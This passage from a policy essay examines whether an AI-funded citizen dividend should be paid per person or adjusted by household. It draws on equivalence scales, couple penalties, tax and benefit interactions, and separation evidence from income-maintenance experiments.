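| Pezer and colleagues, equal welfare | 1.22 | 1.48 | $1,637 | $2,710 |
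| Svavarsdottir and colleagues | 1.18 | 1.35 | $1,695 | $2,963 |

The European estimates from 2025 mostly suggest that equal shares favor large families more than the official scales imply, but this isn't settled. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring the cost of children* concludes that recent estimates for an average family are generally close to the official OECD scales, and the high estimates from people's own ratings suggest that equal shares favor large families less than the scales imply.

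### Why spending data cannot settle the matter

Better surveys won't remove all of the disagreement. In 1979 the economists Robert Pollak and Terence Wales pointed out that a family's spending shows what it prefers to buy given its size, but not how well off it is compared with a household of another size.

Suppose one economist believes that a couple with a baby on $50,000 lives as well as a childless couple on $42,000, and another believes the right figure is $35,000. They can still agree about what each household would buy at every income and set of prices, so shopping records could not prove either of them wrong.

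Let *V*(*p*, *Y*, *z*) be the well-being that a household of type *z* gets from income *Y* at prices *p*. An economist could apply a different increasing function to *V* for each type of household. Every household would still rank its options in the same order and buy the same things, but the incomes at which two types are equally well off would change. Later work showed that economists can use spending data to estimate how a scale changes with prices, but not its level at the starting prices.

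Economists can therefore derive a scale from spending data only by adding an assumption, such as Engel's idea that households spending the same share of their budget on food are equally well off. The assumption may be reasonable, but economists can't test it with the spending data.

Browning and colleagues think the question itself is flawed because well-being belongs to individuals, not households. They instead ask what fraction of a couple's spending one partner would need when living alone to be as well off, from the goods they consume, as when living with the other. They call this fraction an indifference scale. Because it compares the same person in two living situations, it doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's.

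To estimate it, they modelled a couple using each partner's tastes, how much the couple shares each good, and how the partners divide what they have. They estimated the tastes from the spending of 1,393 single women and 1,574 single men in Canada, then worked out the sharing and division from 1,610 couples. This works if people's tastes stay much the same when they move in together, or change in ways the economists can model.

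Without sharing, the couples would have had to pay 27 to 41 percent more for what they consumed. A woman living alone would have needed 58 to 74 percent of the couple's spending to be as well off as she was in the couple, and a man 50 to 70 percent. The OECD-modified scale implies 67 percent for both, because it gives one person a weight of 1 and a couple a weight of 1.5. The square-root scale implies 71 percent. For adults, then, a method that avoids the Pollak and Wales problem gives numbers fairly close to the official ones.

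The spread comes mostly from clothing, recreation, alcohol and tobacco, where couples' spending didn't fit a pattern of sharing. The economists couldn't tell whether living together had changed people's tastes or whether, for example, partners were smoking less for each other's sake. Their study also covered only couples in which both partners worked full time, and it left out rent, the cost people share most. It helps less with children, because they don't live alone and there is no record of what they would buy if they did.

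### What changes if the dividend grows large

The official scales give a family the same weight whether it is poor or rich. Koulovatianos, Schröder and Schmidt (2005), in *On the income dependence of equivalence scales*, tested this by asking people in Germany and France how much income different families need to live equally well. In both countries, the weights for larger households fell as the income of the comparison household rose.

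The same economists suggested a reason in *Family-Type Subsistence Incomes* (Koulovatianos, Schröder and Schmidt, 2006). Each type of family may have some costs that don't grow with income. Suppose a couple needs $6,000 plus 1.2 times a single person's income to live equally well. To match a single person on $15,000, the couple needs $24,000, so their weight is 1.6. To match someone on $100,000, they need $126,000, so their weight is 1.26.

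If each person's whole income is an equal dividend of $15,000, the couple has $30,000 and lives as well as a single person on $20,000, a third better than someone living alone on one dividend. At $100,000 each, the couple has $200,000 and lives as well as a single person on about $162,000, which is 62 percent better. The advantage of sharing a home would grow with the dividend, but it would matter less because people on $100,000 can already afford basics such as heating.

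Pezer and colleagues found that household weights fall steeply as living standards rise. A couple's weight dropped from 1.65 at a bare minimum standard of living to 1.10 at a very high one, and the weight of a couple with two children dropped from 1.95 to 1.16. The result depends heavily on their model. They assumed that each type of household has a minimum cost, *F*, which is larger for bigger households, and that reaching any level of well-being *U* above the minimum costs *F* + *BU*. *B* depends only on how a household divides its extra money among different goods, not on how many people share them. Since *B* is similar for all households, the weights must approach something near 1 as *U* grows. The model would imply that a rich family of eight needs barely more than a rich person living alone, which can't be right if each of the eight wants their own car and holidays.

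The evidence from ordinary incomes is also mixed, and nobody has data on a society in which almost everyone is rich. Rapp and Thévenon compared reference households at half the average income and at one and a half times the average. In most countries' spending data, the relative cost of children was almost the same at both incomes. Based on people's own ratings, it was lower for richer parents in some countries, including France, Italy, Ireland and Sweden.

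These doubts hardly matter for a dividend near $1,000 a person, because the payment is too small to move a household far up the income range. They matter more for plans like the AI Futures Project's $1 million a year for each American adult. If weights fall with income, a government that used today's OECD-modified weights for very large payments would give big households more than it needed to. It could correct this only by basing the weights on each household's total income, but a citizen dividend is not supposed to depend on income.

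### Equal money or equal living standards

People who see the dividend as a return on common property can argue that none of this is relevant, because flatmates create the savings themselves by sharing a kitchen, and the state has no better reason to deduct those savings from a dividend than from wages. Scale-adjusted payments would also create a couple penalty, since two single adults in the example would lose a combined $734 or so by moving in together.

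Equal payments don't produce equal living standards. Under the OECD-modified equivalence scale, paying every adult $1,000 raises a couple's living standard by a third more than it raises that of a widow living alone. She didn't choose to live alone, and her rent didn't halve when her husband died. If the purpose of the payment is to help people live decently, that difference counts against equal shares.

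This is a good objection to the idea that equal shares are fair in every sense, but a weaker argument for equivalence scales. A scale adjusts only for household size, not for other differences in need. In the example, a millionaire living alone would get $1,469, while each partner in a poor couple would get $1,101. Equalizing what the dividend adds to each household's living standard makes sense only if the households were equally well off to begin with.

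In a 2017 French survey cited by Rapp and Thévenon, 39 percent of lone-parent households said that they were struggling financially or couldn't avoid debt, compared with 20 percent of other households. Moving from equal shares to OECD-modified weights could cut a lone parent's payment from $3,000 to $2,350. An equal share for every person, children included, would probably do more for these families, even though equal shares aren't usually justified by need. A widow would do better with help that depends on her income and rent.

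While the dividend is a small addition to wages and pensions, the case for ignoring household size is stronger than the case for adjusting for it. At $1,000 a person, a couple's advantage over someone living alone is worth about $333 a year. The property argument becomes harder to defend if AI replaces most wages and people live on the dividend. At $15,000 a person with no other income, a family of four would live as well as a single adult on about $28,600, while someone living alone would have $15,000 and the full rent to pay.

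## Paying individuals or paying households

A government that adjusts payments for household size, or makes one payment to each household, has to find out who lives with whom and update its records as people move. It doesn't need this information if it pays everyone the same amount.

To pay individuals, officials need proof that each person exists and qualifies, and an account to send the money to. Some people have no bank account, and officials also have to learn about deaths and catch duplicate claims. Paying households adds the task of tracking who lives together, which changes when, for example, a woman's boyfriend moves in.

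### Deciding who counts as a household

Legislators who want household payments need to define a household. They could count only married couples, who are listed in a register, but unmarried couples would keep two single payments while married ones lost money. They could add couples who live together as if married, but officials would have to decide whether a boyfriend who stays four nights a week counts as a partner. Or they could count everyone at an address. This best fits the idea of household economies of scale, since flatmates also share a boiler, but it would cut the payments of students who share a flat and of a widow whose grown son moves back home.

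People also have to report changes in their household. With scale-adjusted payments, a couple loses money by reporting that they have moved in together and gains by reporting that they have split up, so officials would hear about break-ups quickly and about new couples late or never. To find unreported couples, they would have to compare addresses across tax, bank and utility records, or visit homes. For an annual dividend, the government could base payments on who lives together on one day, such as January 1. This would require fewer reports, but a couple who separated on January 2 would spend the rest of the year paying two rents out of a payment meant for one household.

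In *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, the basic income advocates Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018) argue that verifying who lives together has become harder. When nearly all couples who lived together were married, officials only had to check a marriage record. Now many couples live together without marrying, and households form and dissolve more often, so officials must either apply arbitrary rules or pry into people's lives at high cost.

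### The arithmetic of the couple penalty

In the example of ten households sharing $21,000, two single adults who move in together under the OECD-modified scale see their combined payment fall from $2,937 to $2,203, a couple penalty of $734. In general:

penalty = *u* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₁₂)

*u* is the payment per unit, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two households before the move, and *w*₁₂ is the weight of the combined household. The table applies this to three kinds of couple, using the same $21,000 example.

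| Who moves in together | Equal share per head | OECD-modified weights | Square-root weights | Flat sum per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single adults | $0 | $734 | $880 | $2,100 |
| A single adult and a lone parent with two children | $0 | $734 | $1,100 | $2,100 |
| Two lone parents with two children each | $0 | $734 | $1,525 | $2,100 |

Under the OECD-modified scale, all three couples lose the same amount because a second adult counts as half a unit however many children there are. Under the square-root scale, larger families lose more. Couples lose the most under a flat sum per household, because they give up one of their two payments.

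These figures hold *u*, the payment per unit, constant. With a fixed pool, the money a couple loses goes to everyone else. If two of the four single adults in the example moved in together, the total weight would fall from 14.3 to 13.8, *u* would rise to $1,522, and the couple would lose $654 instead of $734. In a country of millions, one couple would hardly change *u*, so they would lose nearly the full $734.

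The penalty also grows with the dividend. At $15,000 per unit, two adults would lose $7,500 a year by moving in together, and at the AI Futures Project's $1 million they would lose $500,000.

A defender of the weights can reply that the couple isn't worse off, because they now pay one rent instead of two. This is true if they save as much as the scale assumes. The weights also help people when they separate: the couple's combined payment rises by a third just as they have to pay for a second home, while equal payments per person would give them nothing extra. But this increase is the same amount the couple lost when they moved in together, so the government can't provide it without also imposing the loss.

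### How taxes can bring the penalty back

Equal shares per head have no couple penalty of their own, but the rest of the tax and benefit system can create one.

Alaskans owe federal income tax on their dividends, and most married Americans file one joint tax return. A single woman whose only income is a $1,000 dividend would owe no tax on it. If she marries a man whose top tax rate is 22 percent and they file together, they owe $220 on her dividend, though marriage may still cut their total tax bill because the tax brackets are wider for couples.

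Congress can't remove every effect of this kind by adjusting the brackets. A tax system can have at most two of these three features: rates that rise with income, equal tax for couples with the same total income, and no change in anyone's tax when they marry.

Suppose a government taxes the first $50,000 of each person's income at 10 percent and the rest at 30 percent. Someone earning $100,000 owes $20,000, and a partner with no income owes nothing. Two people earning $50,000 each owe $10,000 together. If marriage doesn't change their taxes, the first couple pays $20,000 and the second pays $10,000 on the same total income. If the government charges both married couples $10,000, the first couple saves $10,000 by marrying. If it charges both $20,000, the second couple pays $10,000 more by marrying. Charging both $15,000 gives the first couple a $5,000 bonus and the second a $5,000 penalty.

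The same problem arises with any set of rising rates. Let *T*(*x*) be the tax on a single person with income *x*. If marriage changes nothing, a couple with incomes *x* and *y* owes *T*(*x*) + *T*(*y*). If couples with equal totals pay equal tax, moving a dollar of income from one spouse to the other can't change that sum. The tax on an extra dollar must therefore be the same at every income, so that:

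*T*(*x*) = *T*(0) + *tx*

*t* is a single flat rate. Britain has mostly taxed spouses as individuals since 1990. Its system has rates that rise with income and is neutral toward marriage, but couples with the same total income can owe different amounts.

*T*(0) can be negative, as it is when people with no other income receive a dividend. If everyone receives an untaxed $10,000 and pays 30 percent on other income, a single person on $20,000 gets $4,000 more than she pays, someone on $100,000 pays a net 20 percent and someone on $200,000 pays a net 25 percent. Richer people pay a larger share of their income even though the rate on each extra dollar is the same. Marriage doesn't change the total two people pay, because a couple collects two dividends and pays 30 percent on their combined income.

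### How benefits can bring it back

Means-tested benefits usually depend on the income of the whole household, so they combine dividends that the government pays to individuals. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of household income. A woman who receives it loses $500 of the benefit when her own $1,000 dividend arrives. If her partner moves in, his dividend reduces her benefit by another $500, in addition to any reduction caused by his wages.

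Alaska limits this with a rule called "hold harmless." Under state law, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 Alaska Statutes* (2024), the Department of Health may not count a dividend as income when deciding who qualifies for need-based help, unless federal law requires it to. Federal law does require this for some programs, and the state then replaces the benefits people lose, including food stamps and Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, according to a budget document from the Alaska Office of Management and Budget.

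The rule matters most to large families because Alaska pays the dividend all at once. In 2026 a family of five received $6,000 in dividends, which could easily have pushed its income above the monthly limit.

In Alaska, the other recipients pay for this protection. A bill analysis in the files of the Alaska Legislature put the cost at $27.34 per recipient in 2001, taken from the money for dividends. The dividend that year was about $1,850, so each recipient gave up roughly 1.5 percent. Congress could protect recipients of a national dividend more simply by telling federal programs to ignore it, as they did for a year with its pandemic payments.

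### One budget or two

Sending each partner a separate payment may not change what the couple buys. In the simplest economic model, a household behaves as if it had one set of preferences and one budget, so its purchases depend on the couple's total income, not on who receives it. Economists call this income pooling. If it holds, a couple will buy the same things whether a $2,000 payment goes to the husband, goes to the wife or is split equally between them.

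Other models allow the partners to want different things. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, describe a couple who choose their spending to maximize:

*μ u*ₐ + *u*ᵦ

*u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the two partners' well-being, and *μ* is the weight the couple's decisions give to the first partner. If money in her own account raises *μ*, spending shifts toward what she wants, even though the couple's total income hasn't changed. Economists can't observe *μ* directly, so they look at goods that only one partner uses. They usually choose clothing because household surveys record men's and women's clothes separately. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses clothing to estimate each adult's share of household resources, without assuming that couples share equally.

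Whether a separate payment raises *μ* depends on what each partner could fall back on in a disagreement. If the fallback is divorce, it shouldn't matter whose account the dividend goes to during the marriage, because each would collect their own share afterward. But many couples who quarrel about money stay unhappily married, each paying for the things they normally look after. Lundberg and Pollak, in *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, show that the payee can then matter, because a wife with her own income can buy more of what she cares about without her husband's agreement.

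Even partners who don't cooperate may end up spending as if they had one budget. Suppose a mother spends $60 a month on the children's shoes and clothes and a father spends $40, and the government moves $10 a month from his account to hers. She may then spend $70 and he $30, so the children have the same clothes and each parent has the same amount left as before. He can't fully offset a transfer above $40, because he has only $40 of spending on the children to cut. *Distributional effects household models separate spheres and income pooling*, a working paper from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, derives a general version of this result and concludes that paying a benefit to one partner may not always change anything.

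Couples who marry after the rules change can also agree on different transfers in advance. Suppose husbands used to collect their wives' dividend of $83 a month and hand over $100. If the government starts paying wives directly, future husbands could agree to hand over only $17. Lundberg and Pollak show that if couples could make such agreements binding before marrying, then for new couples the marriage market would cancel the whole effect of paying wives directly. But few couples write such contracts, and without them the long-run effect could take many forms.

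Who receives the dividend probably matters least to a couple who both earn and share an account, and most to someone with no earnings whose partner keeps his money to himself. The Women's Budget Group's *Distribution of Money* (2021) cites a 2010 EU study suggesting that about 30 percent of couples didn't fully pool their income.

### When Britain began paying mothers

The best-known test comes from Britain. The government used to give parents a tax allowance for children, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. Child Benefit, a tax-free cash payment to the mother, began in April 1977, and the allowances disappeared by 1979, according to the parliamentary briefing *Research Paper 98/79* (1998). The switch moved about 6 percent of an average family's spending from one parent to the other. Since families hadn't chosen the switch, economists could compare their spending before and after.

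Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales did so in 1997 with data from a national spending survey. They found that families spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's after the change, which shouldn't happen if couples pool their income. Fisher's *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (2015) summarizes a 2008 follow-up by Jennifer Ward-Batts, whose estimates imply that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22 percent and spending on men's fell by about 43 percent. Families also spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and meals out, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

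The weakness of the 1997 study is its lack of a comparison group, since more women were taking jobs in those years and fashions and prices were also changing. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, reproduced the original result but found that childless couples, whom the reform didn't affect, had also started spending relatively more on women's clothing. When she used these couples as a comparison group, the change among parents was no longer statistically significant, as Fisher (2014) notes in a working paper with the same title as his article. Ward-Batts, however, found no similar shift among childless married couples.

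The comparison with childless couples concerns only women's clothing, so it can't explain the rise in spending on children. That rise may instead reflect the payment's name. The reform replaced an entry in the father's pay packet with a payment called Child Benefit, and parents may spend more on their children when money is labelled for that purpose. A citizen dividend would give adults money with no such label.

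A second British reform gave Fisher a better comparison. Until 2003, low-paid working families usually received tax credits, which topped up their wages, through the main earner's pay. From April that year, the part for children went to the parent who looked after them, and that October 87 percent of these payments to couples went to the woman. For a family with two children, the payment was worth about 8 percent of household spending. Fisher studied 3,757 couples with children, comparing low-income couples, whom the reform affected most, with middle-income couples, whom it affected less.

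Spending on women's and men's clothing, which had shifted in the 1970s, showed no significant change. Clothes had become much cheaper by then and took up about 5 percent of household spending, compared with 12 percent in the 1970s data, so couples may have had less reason to argue about them. Low-income couples spent more on toys and musical instruments, and about 34 percent less on gambling.

Two of Fisher's other results complicate the idea that paying mothers helps children. Men in the most affected families seem to have paid less maintenance to their former partners, which left less money for their children from those relationships, though this estimate is imprecise. Spending on home improvements also rose sharply while holiday spending fell. Fisher suggests that a woman who thinks her relationship might end would rather spend on the home, since she is likely to keep living there. He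 reports a 108.6 percent rise in home improvement spending, but his coefficient implies an almost twelvefold increase, so the percentage appears to have a misplaced decimal point. Low-income couples spent an average of only £1.31 a week on improvements before the reform, so a few large purchases could produce a jump like that.

Researchers have since run randomized trials, mostly in poorer countries, to test whether it matters who is paid. In rural Morocco, Benhassine and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned a small education payment to fathers in some areas and to mothers in others. Children stayed in school more whichever parent was paid. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly chose at random whether to send money to the husband or the wife, and Haushofer and Shapiro (2016) reported that this made little difference to what households bought. In Burkina Faso, Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga found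 that fathers put more of the money into livestock, cash crops and housing, and that paying mothers didn't clearly improve children's health or schooling.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that paying husbands and wives separately would change most family budgets much. A better argument for individual payment is that an adult who needed to leave the household would already have money arriving in an account they control.

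### Iran, the United States and Britain

Governments have combined individual and household rules in several ways.

| Payment | How the government sets the amount | Whose account | What a couple loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | The same for each person | Each adult's | Nothing |
| Iran's transfers from 2010 | The same for each person | The head of the household's | Nothing |
| First U.S. pandemic payment, 2020 | Per person, with an income limit for each tax return | The one named on the return | Nothing for most couples, but some lost money by marrying |
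| Britain's Universal Credit | By household | Usually one account per couple | About £183 a month if both are 25 or over |

Iran calculated its cash payments per person but sent them to the head of the household. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, bread and electricity, which it had long subsidized, and compensated people in cash. Officials had planned to pay poorer households more, but after collecting information on incomes they gave up on ranking families accurately and set the same amount for everyone, 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. A family of five received 2,275,000 rials, which went to the head of the household, normally the husband. Marrying didn't reduce a couple's combined payment, but a wife couldn't collect her own share, so a woman could lose control of her money when she married.

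Inflation then eroded most of the transfer's value. At 2026 exchange rates, 455,000 rials is worth less than 50 cents. In January 2026 the government introduced a monthly food credit of 10 million rials per person, then worth about $7, which people can spend only on basic groceries. Like the cash, it goes to the household head. Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reported in October that the government was preparing larger coupons as a U.S. blockade hurt the economy.

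The scheme is also becoming less universal. In October, Miller wrote that the government had delayed the promised increases and tightened the rules, and that 15 million people, about one Iranian in six, might lose the credit (*Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion*, 2026). In November, Miller wrote that exclusions had begun (*Iran Regime's Food Voucher Scheme Excludes Millions*, 2026). Both articles appeared on a website hostile to the Iranian government, so their figures should be treated with caution. The American-funded broadcaster Radio Farda questioned whether the credit can protect anyone's purchasing power while prices rise so fast (*آیا کالابرگ به طرحی غیرقابل اتکا برای مردم و فروشندگان تبدیل می‌شود؟*). Iran ranks people by the resources of their whole household, so excluding the better-off brings back a couple penalty, since a poor woman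 who marries a richer man can lose her credit.

The United States paid its pandemic relief through the tax system because it was the quickest way to reach most people. The first payment, in spring 2020, was $1,200 for each adult and $500 for each child under 17. It shrank by 5 cents for every dollar of income above $75,000 for a single person, $112,500 for most lone parents and $150,000 for a married couple filing together. The limit for a married couple was twice the limit for a single person, but less than the combined limits for a lone parent and a single person, so some couples received less if they were married. For example, a lone parent with one child who earned $112,500 and a partner who earned $75,000 would have received $2,900 between them if unmarried. As a married couple, they would have been $37,500 over the limit and received $1,025. Other couples gained by being married. Someone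 earning $100,000 and a partner with no income would have received $1,200 unmarried and $2,400 married.

The law treated each spouse as owning half of a joint payment, but the tax authority sent the whole amount to one account. A woman who had separated since her last joint return could find that her $1,200 had gone to her husband. The first law also refused payment to both spouses on a joint return if one of them lacked a Social Security number, even if the other was a citizen who would have been paid if unmarried. Congress reversed this in December 2020. A 20-year-old student whose parents claimed her as a dependent got nothing, and her parents didn't get the $500 child payment for her. Congress included adult dependents in the third payment, in 2021.

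Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, treats couples as a unit. Partners claim together and usually receive a single monthly payment (Child Poverty Action Group, *Universal credit*). The basic amount depends on age and on whether the claimant lives with a partner (Citizens Advice, *Check how Universal Credit has changed in 2026*). Since April 2026 a single person aged 25 or over has received £424.90 a month and a couple £666.97. Two single claimants who move in together as a couple therefore lose £182.83 a month, or about £2,200 a year. The couple's rate is 1.57 times the single rate, close to the OECD-modified weight of 1.5 for two adults.

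Couples can ask the government to split the payment between them, but it agrees only in particular cases, such as when partners have difficulty managing a single payment, according to CPAG's *Universal credit Scottish choices*. The partner who has to ask may be the one least able to, since a controlling partner is likely to notice when half the money stops arriving. The Scottish Government wanted to go further. British ministers, describing early talks about its plan, said they couldn't estimate the cost until the two governments had agreed on a design, according to a reply in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Claimants in Scotland can now choose to be paid twice a month and have rent sent straight to the landlord, but Citizens Advice's *Change how your Universal Credit is paid in Scotland* doesn't list split payments among the choices.

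Universal Credit is hard to split between partners because it is calculated as one sum for the couple, with no obvious way to divide it. An official would have to decide who gets the money for rent and children, and whose share falls when one partner earns more. A flat dividend avoids this because each adult's share doesn't depend on the household.

### The case for strictly individual payment

Van Parijs and Vanderborght want payments to be individual in two ways, with each adult receiving their own money and the amount not depending on whom they live with. Iran's transfers met only the second condition. A government could instead meet only the first by putting a couple on a reduced rate and sending each partner half.

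They defend separate payments because a woman with little or no income of her own will usually have more say over spending, and find it easier to leave, if money comes to her by right than if her partner is paid more because of her. They want the amount to be independent of the household to avoid intrusive checks and what they call a "loneliness trap." If people lose money by moving in together, fewer will do so, and society will need more housing while losing the company and help that people give each other at home.

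The usual objection to strictly individual payments is that they favor people who share a home. Van Parijs and Vanderborght accept this, but think a government should still encourage people to live together rather than penalize them for it. Their answer is reasonable for two friends deciding whether to rent together, but it offers little to people who can't choose, such as a disabled man whose home has no room for a lodger.

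Their proposal also removes less of the loneliness trap than it seems to. They would keep public assistance, under its existing conditions, as a top-up for people who now receive more than the basic income, and those conditions usually include household size. Suppose assistance brings a single adult up to $1,000 a month and a couple up to $1,500. The government then introduces a basic income of $700 per adult and tops it up so that nobody loses. A person living alone gets $700 plus $300, and a couple gets $1,400 plus $100. Two single people who move in together still lose $500 a month between them, as before. With a basic income of $900 they would lose $200, and the loss would disappear only at $1,000. An AI dividend of $1,000 a year, or $83 a month, would leave the penalty for people on assistance unchanged.

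## Effects on marriage, separation and living alone

A dividend that pays every adult the same amount has no couple penalty, but it can still change who lives with whom. A wife with no earnings may be able to leave her husband, and a 25-year-old may be able to leave his parents' house. It can also keep a couple together by reducing arguments over rent and debt, or let two people who live with their parents set up a home together.

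Social scientists have usually assumed that a modest rise in income makes poor couples' marriages more stable. Cain, in *The Income Maintenance Experiments and the Issues of Marital Stability*, a 1986 conference paper, gave three reasons to doubt this. Divorce became more common over decades in which incomes rose, extra money pays for the second home that a separation requires, and people who earn more may have traits that also make their marriages last. The third reason weakens much of the evidence that higher income keeps couples together. Hoffman and Duncan (1995), for example, found in *The Effect of Incomes, Wages, and AFDC Benefits on Marital Disruption* that couples were less likely to divorce when the husband earned more, but a high-earning husband may also be more reliable at home.

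Which effect is larger probably depends on the size of the payment. Suppose a husband earns $40,000, his wife earns nothing, and she would have $10,000 a year if she left. Under the OECD-modified scale, if the couple share their income equally, she now lives as well as a single person on about $26,700, so leaving would cut her living standard by 63 percent. With a dividend of $1,000 each, the cut would be 61 percent. With $15,000 each, the cut would be 46 percent, and she would have $25,000 a year, enough in many places to rent a home.

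### The Seattle-Denver experiment

The U.S. government paid for four trials of guaranteed income between 1968 and 1978. The largest, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled 2,770 couples as well as lone parents. It tested a negative income tax, in which the government guarantees each household a minimum and takes part of it back as the household earns:

payment = *G* − *tE*

*G* is the guarantee, which was larger for bigger households, *E* is the household's earnings, and *t* is the share of each dollar earned that the government takes back. Researchers tried guarantees of $3,800, $4,800 and $5,600 a year for a family of four, when the median American family income was $10,300. Payments fell by 50 to 80 cents for each dollar earned, and in some plans this rate was lower at higher earnings. Most couples joined for three years and the rest for five, though the researchers later moved a few to a 20-year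 plan. Some couples received only payments, others only subsidized job training and counseling, and the largest group received both. The control couples could use only the existing welfare program, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which paid almost nothing to a family with both parents at home.

These payments differed from a flat dividend in a way that matters for separation. The table uses the plans that Cain and Wissoker (1988) describe in *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*. It assumes a father who earns $6,000, a mother who earns nothing, two children who stay with her, and a withdrawal rate of 50 cents per dollar.

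| Scheme | Couple and children together | Mother and children if he leaves | Father if he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing welfare | $0 | $3,200 | $0 |
| $3,800 guarantee | $800 | $3,200 | $0 |
| $5,600 guarantee | $2,600 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Flat dividend of $1,000 a person | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

Under either guarantee, this family collected $2,400 more by splitting up, because the father's earnings no longer reduced the payment. A flat dividend would pay the family $4,000 in total whether or not the parents separated. It would still make leaving easier for the mother, who would take $3,000 with her.

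Existing welfare rewarded separation even more than the experiment did, by $3,200. The $3,800 guarantee left a separated mother no better off than welfare would have, but it also paid couples who stayed together, so economists expected it to reduce separations. They were less sure about the $5,600 guarantee, which also raised a separated mother's income by $1,800.

In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that the cheapest plan, a $3,800 guarantee, had the largest effect on separation. They estimated that over the first two years it raised the yearly chance of separation by 63 percent for Black couples, 83 percent for Mexican American couples and 194 percent for white couples. They counted a couple as separated after 30 days apart if one partner signed a statement. The estimates fell as more data came in. In *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs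 on Marital Dissolution*, Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980) still found an increase among Black and white couples but none among Mexican Americans. In their final report in 1983, the increase was 53 percent for white couples and 57 percent for Black couples on the five-year plans, and 10 and 16 percent on the three-year plans.

By then the early figures had already influenced the debate in Washington. President Carter's administration had argued in 1978 that extending cash aid to two-parent families would stop welfare from driving fathers away, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan questioned the official defending the plan about the Seattle-Denver results. Conservative writers such as Charles Murray later cited the results as proof that guaranteed income breaks up families.

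Groeneveld and his colleagues suggested three reasons why a plan that paid a separated mother no more than welfare did would make her more likely to leave: couples in the experiment knew better what they would receive after separating, the payments involved less paperwork, and they carried less shame. But a mother who is set on leaving will eventually learn about welfare and fill in the forms, so poor information and paperwork might delay her departure by some months without preventing it. Shame is harder to dismiss as an explanation, though nobody measured it.

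### The reanalysis and the reply

Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?*, reanalyzed the same records. They included only couples with children, used every year of data instead of the first three, and analyzed couples who received only payments apart from those who also received training. About 57 of every 1,000 couples on payments alone separated each year, compared with 50 in the control group. This 14 percent difference could be due to chance. At those rates, 444 of every 1,000 couples on payments alone would have separated over ten years, compared with 401 in the control group.

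Cain and Wissoker thought even a 14 percent difference was too high, because 20 percent of control couples had dropped out of the study but only 12 percent of the couples on payments. A wife on payments whose husband left had a good reason to keep answering questionnaires, since her checks were about to grow, while a control wife had no such reason. The researchers therefore probably missed more separations in the control group. Cain and Wissoker assumed that control couples who dropped out separated 25 percent more often than those who stayed, and that couples on payments who dropped out separated half as often. That cut the difference to about 5 percent. The assumptions are plausible, but no one observed whether the couples who dropped out separated.

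Timing also seems to have inflated the early results. A couple who expect to split up anyway have a reason to do it while the payments last. Cain and Wissoker estimated that couples on payments separated more often at first and less often later, so that the gap largely disappeared over five to seven years, although their estimates of this trend were imprecise. A short trial can also understate separations, because a wife who would leave if the payments were permanent may not rely on three years of checks. Groeneveld's team believed this was the larger problem and pointed to bigger effects on the five-year plans than on the three-year ones. That difference disappeared when Cain and Wissoker used all the years of data.

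In their own results, couples who received both payments and training separated 38 percent more often than the control group, and Black couples in this group still separated at least 64 percent more often after the adjustment for dropouts. Training alone had little effect, so it doesn't easily explain these increases. Much of the dispute is about whether to analyze these couples together with those who received only payments. Combining the two groups gives 1,481 couples instead of 518 and a much better chance of detecting an effect, but it also attributes any effect of the training to the payments.

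Cain and Wissoker published their full analysis in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1990. Hannan and Tuma replied in the same journal, defending their conclusion that the payments had raised separation rates, and Cain and Wissoker responded. The exchange didn't settle the matter, and the data may not be enough to settle it. In Cain's 1986 estimates for white couples on payments alone, the margin of error runs from about 20 percent fewer separations to about 70 percent more. David Ellwood, who commented on the paper at the conference, agreed that the evidence for a large effect wasn't decisive but thought the evidence was too thin to show no effect.

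The other three American experiments provide little evidence on separation. In the rural experiment, only about 2 percent of couples separated, too few to compare. The Gary, Indiana, experiment showed no effect, but Groeneveld's team distrusted its records. The New Jersey and Pennsylvania results looked inconclusive until the same team reanalyzed them and found more separations among couples on payments.

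The payments are therefore very unlikely to have doubled separations, though they may have increased them modestly. Because the payments rose when a couple split, even a proven increase would be weak evidence about a dividend that each person keeps whether or not they separate.

### Mincome

Canada ran a similar experiment, Mincome, in Manitoba in the 1970s. Like the American payments, its guarantee depended on the household and shrank as the family earned more. In Winnipeg the researchers chose families at random, but in the small farming town of Dauphin every household could apply. Dauphin was a rare test of how a whole community responds when it knows the money is available, though only about a third of residents ever qualified for payments.

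The governments paying for Mincome ended it before researchers had analyzed most of the data. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget used provincial health records to compare Dauphin's residents with similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. Her 2011 study, *The Town with No Poverty*, found no increase in family breakup. This is evidence against a large effect, but the town had only about 10,000 people and the payments lasted about three years, so the study could easily have missed a small one.

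### A thousand dollars a month in Illinois and Texas

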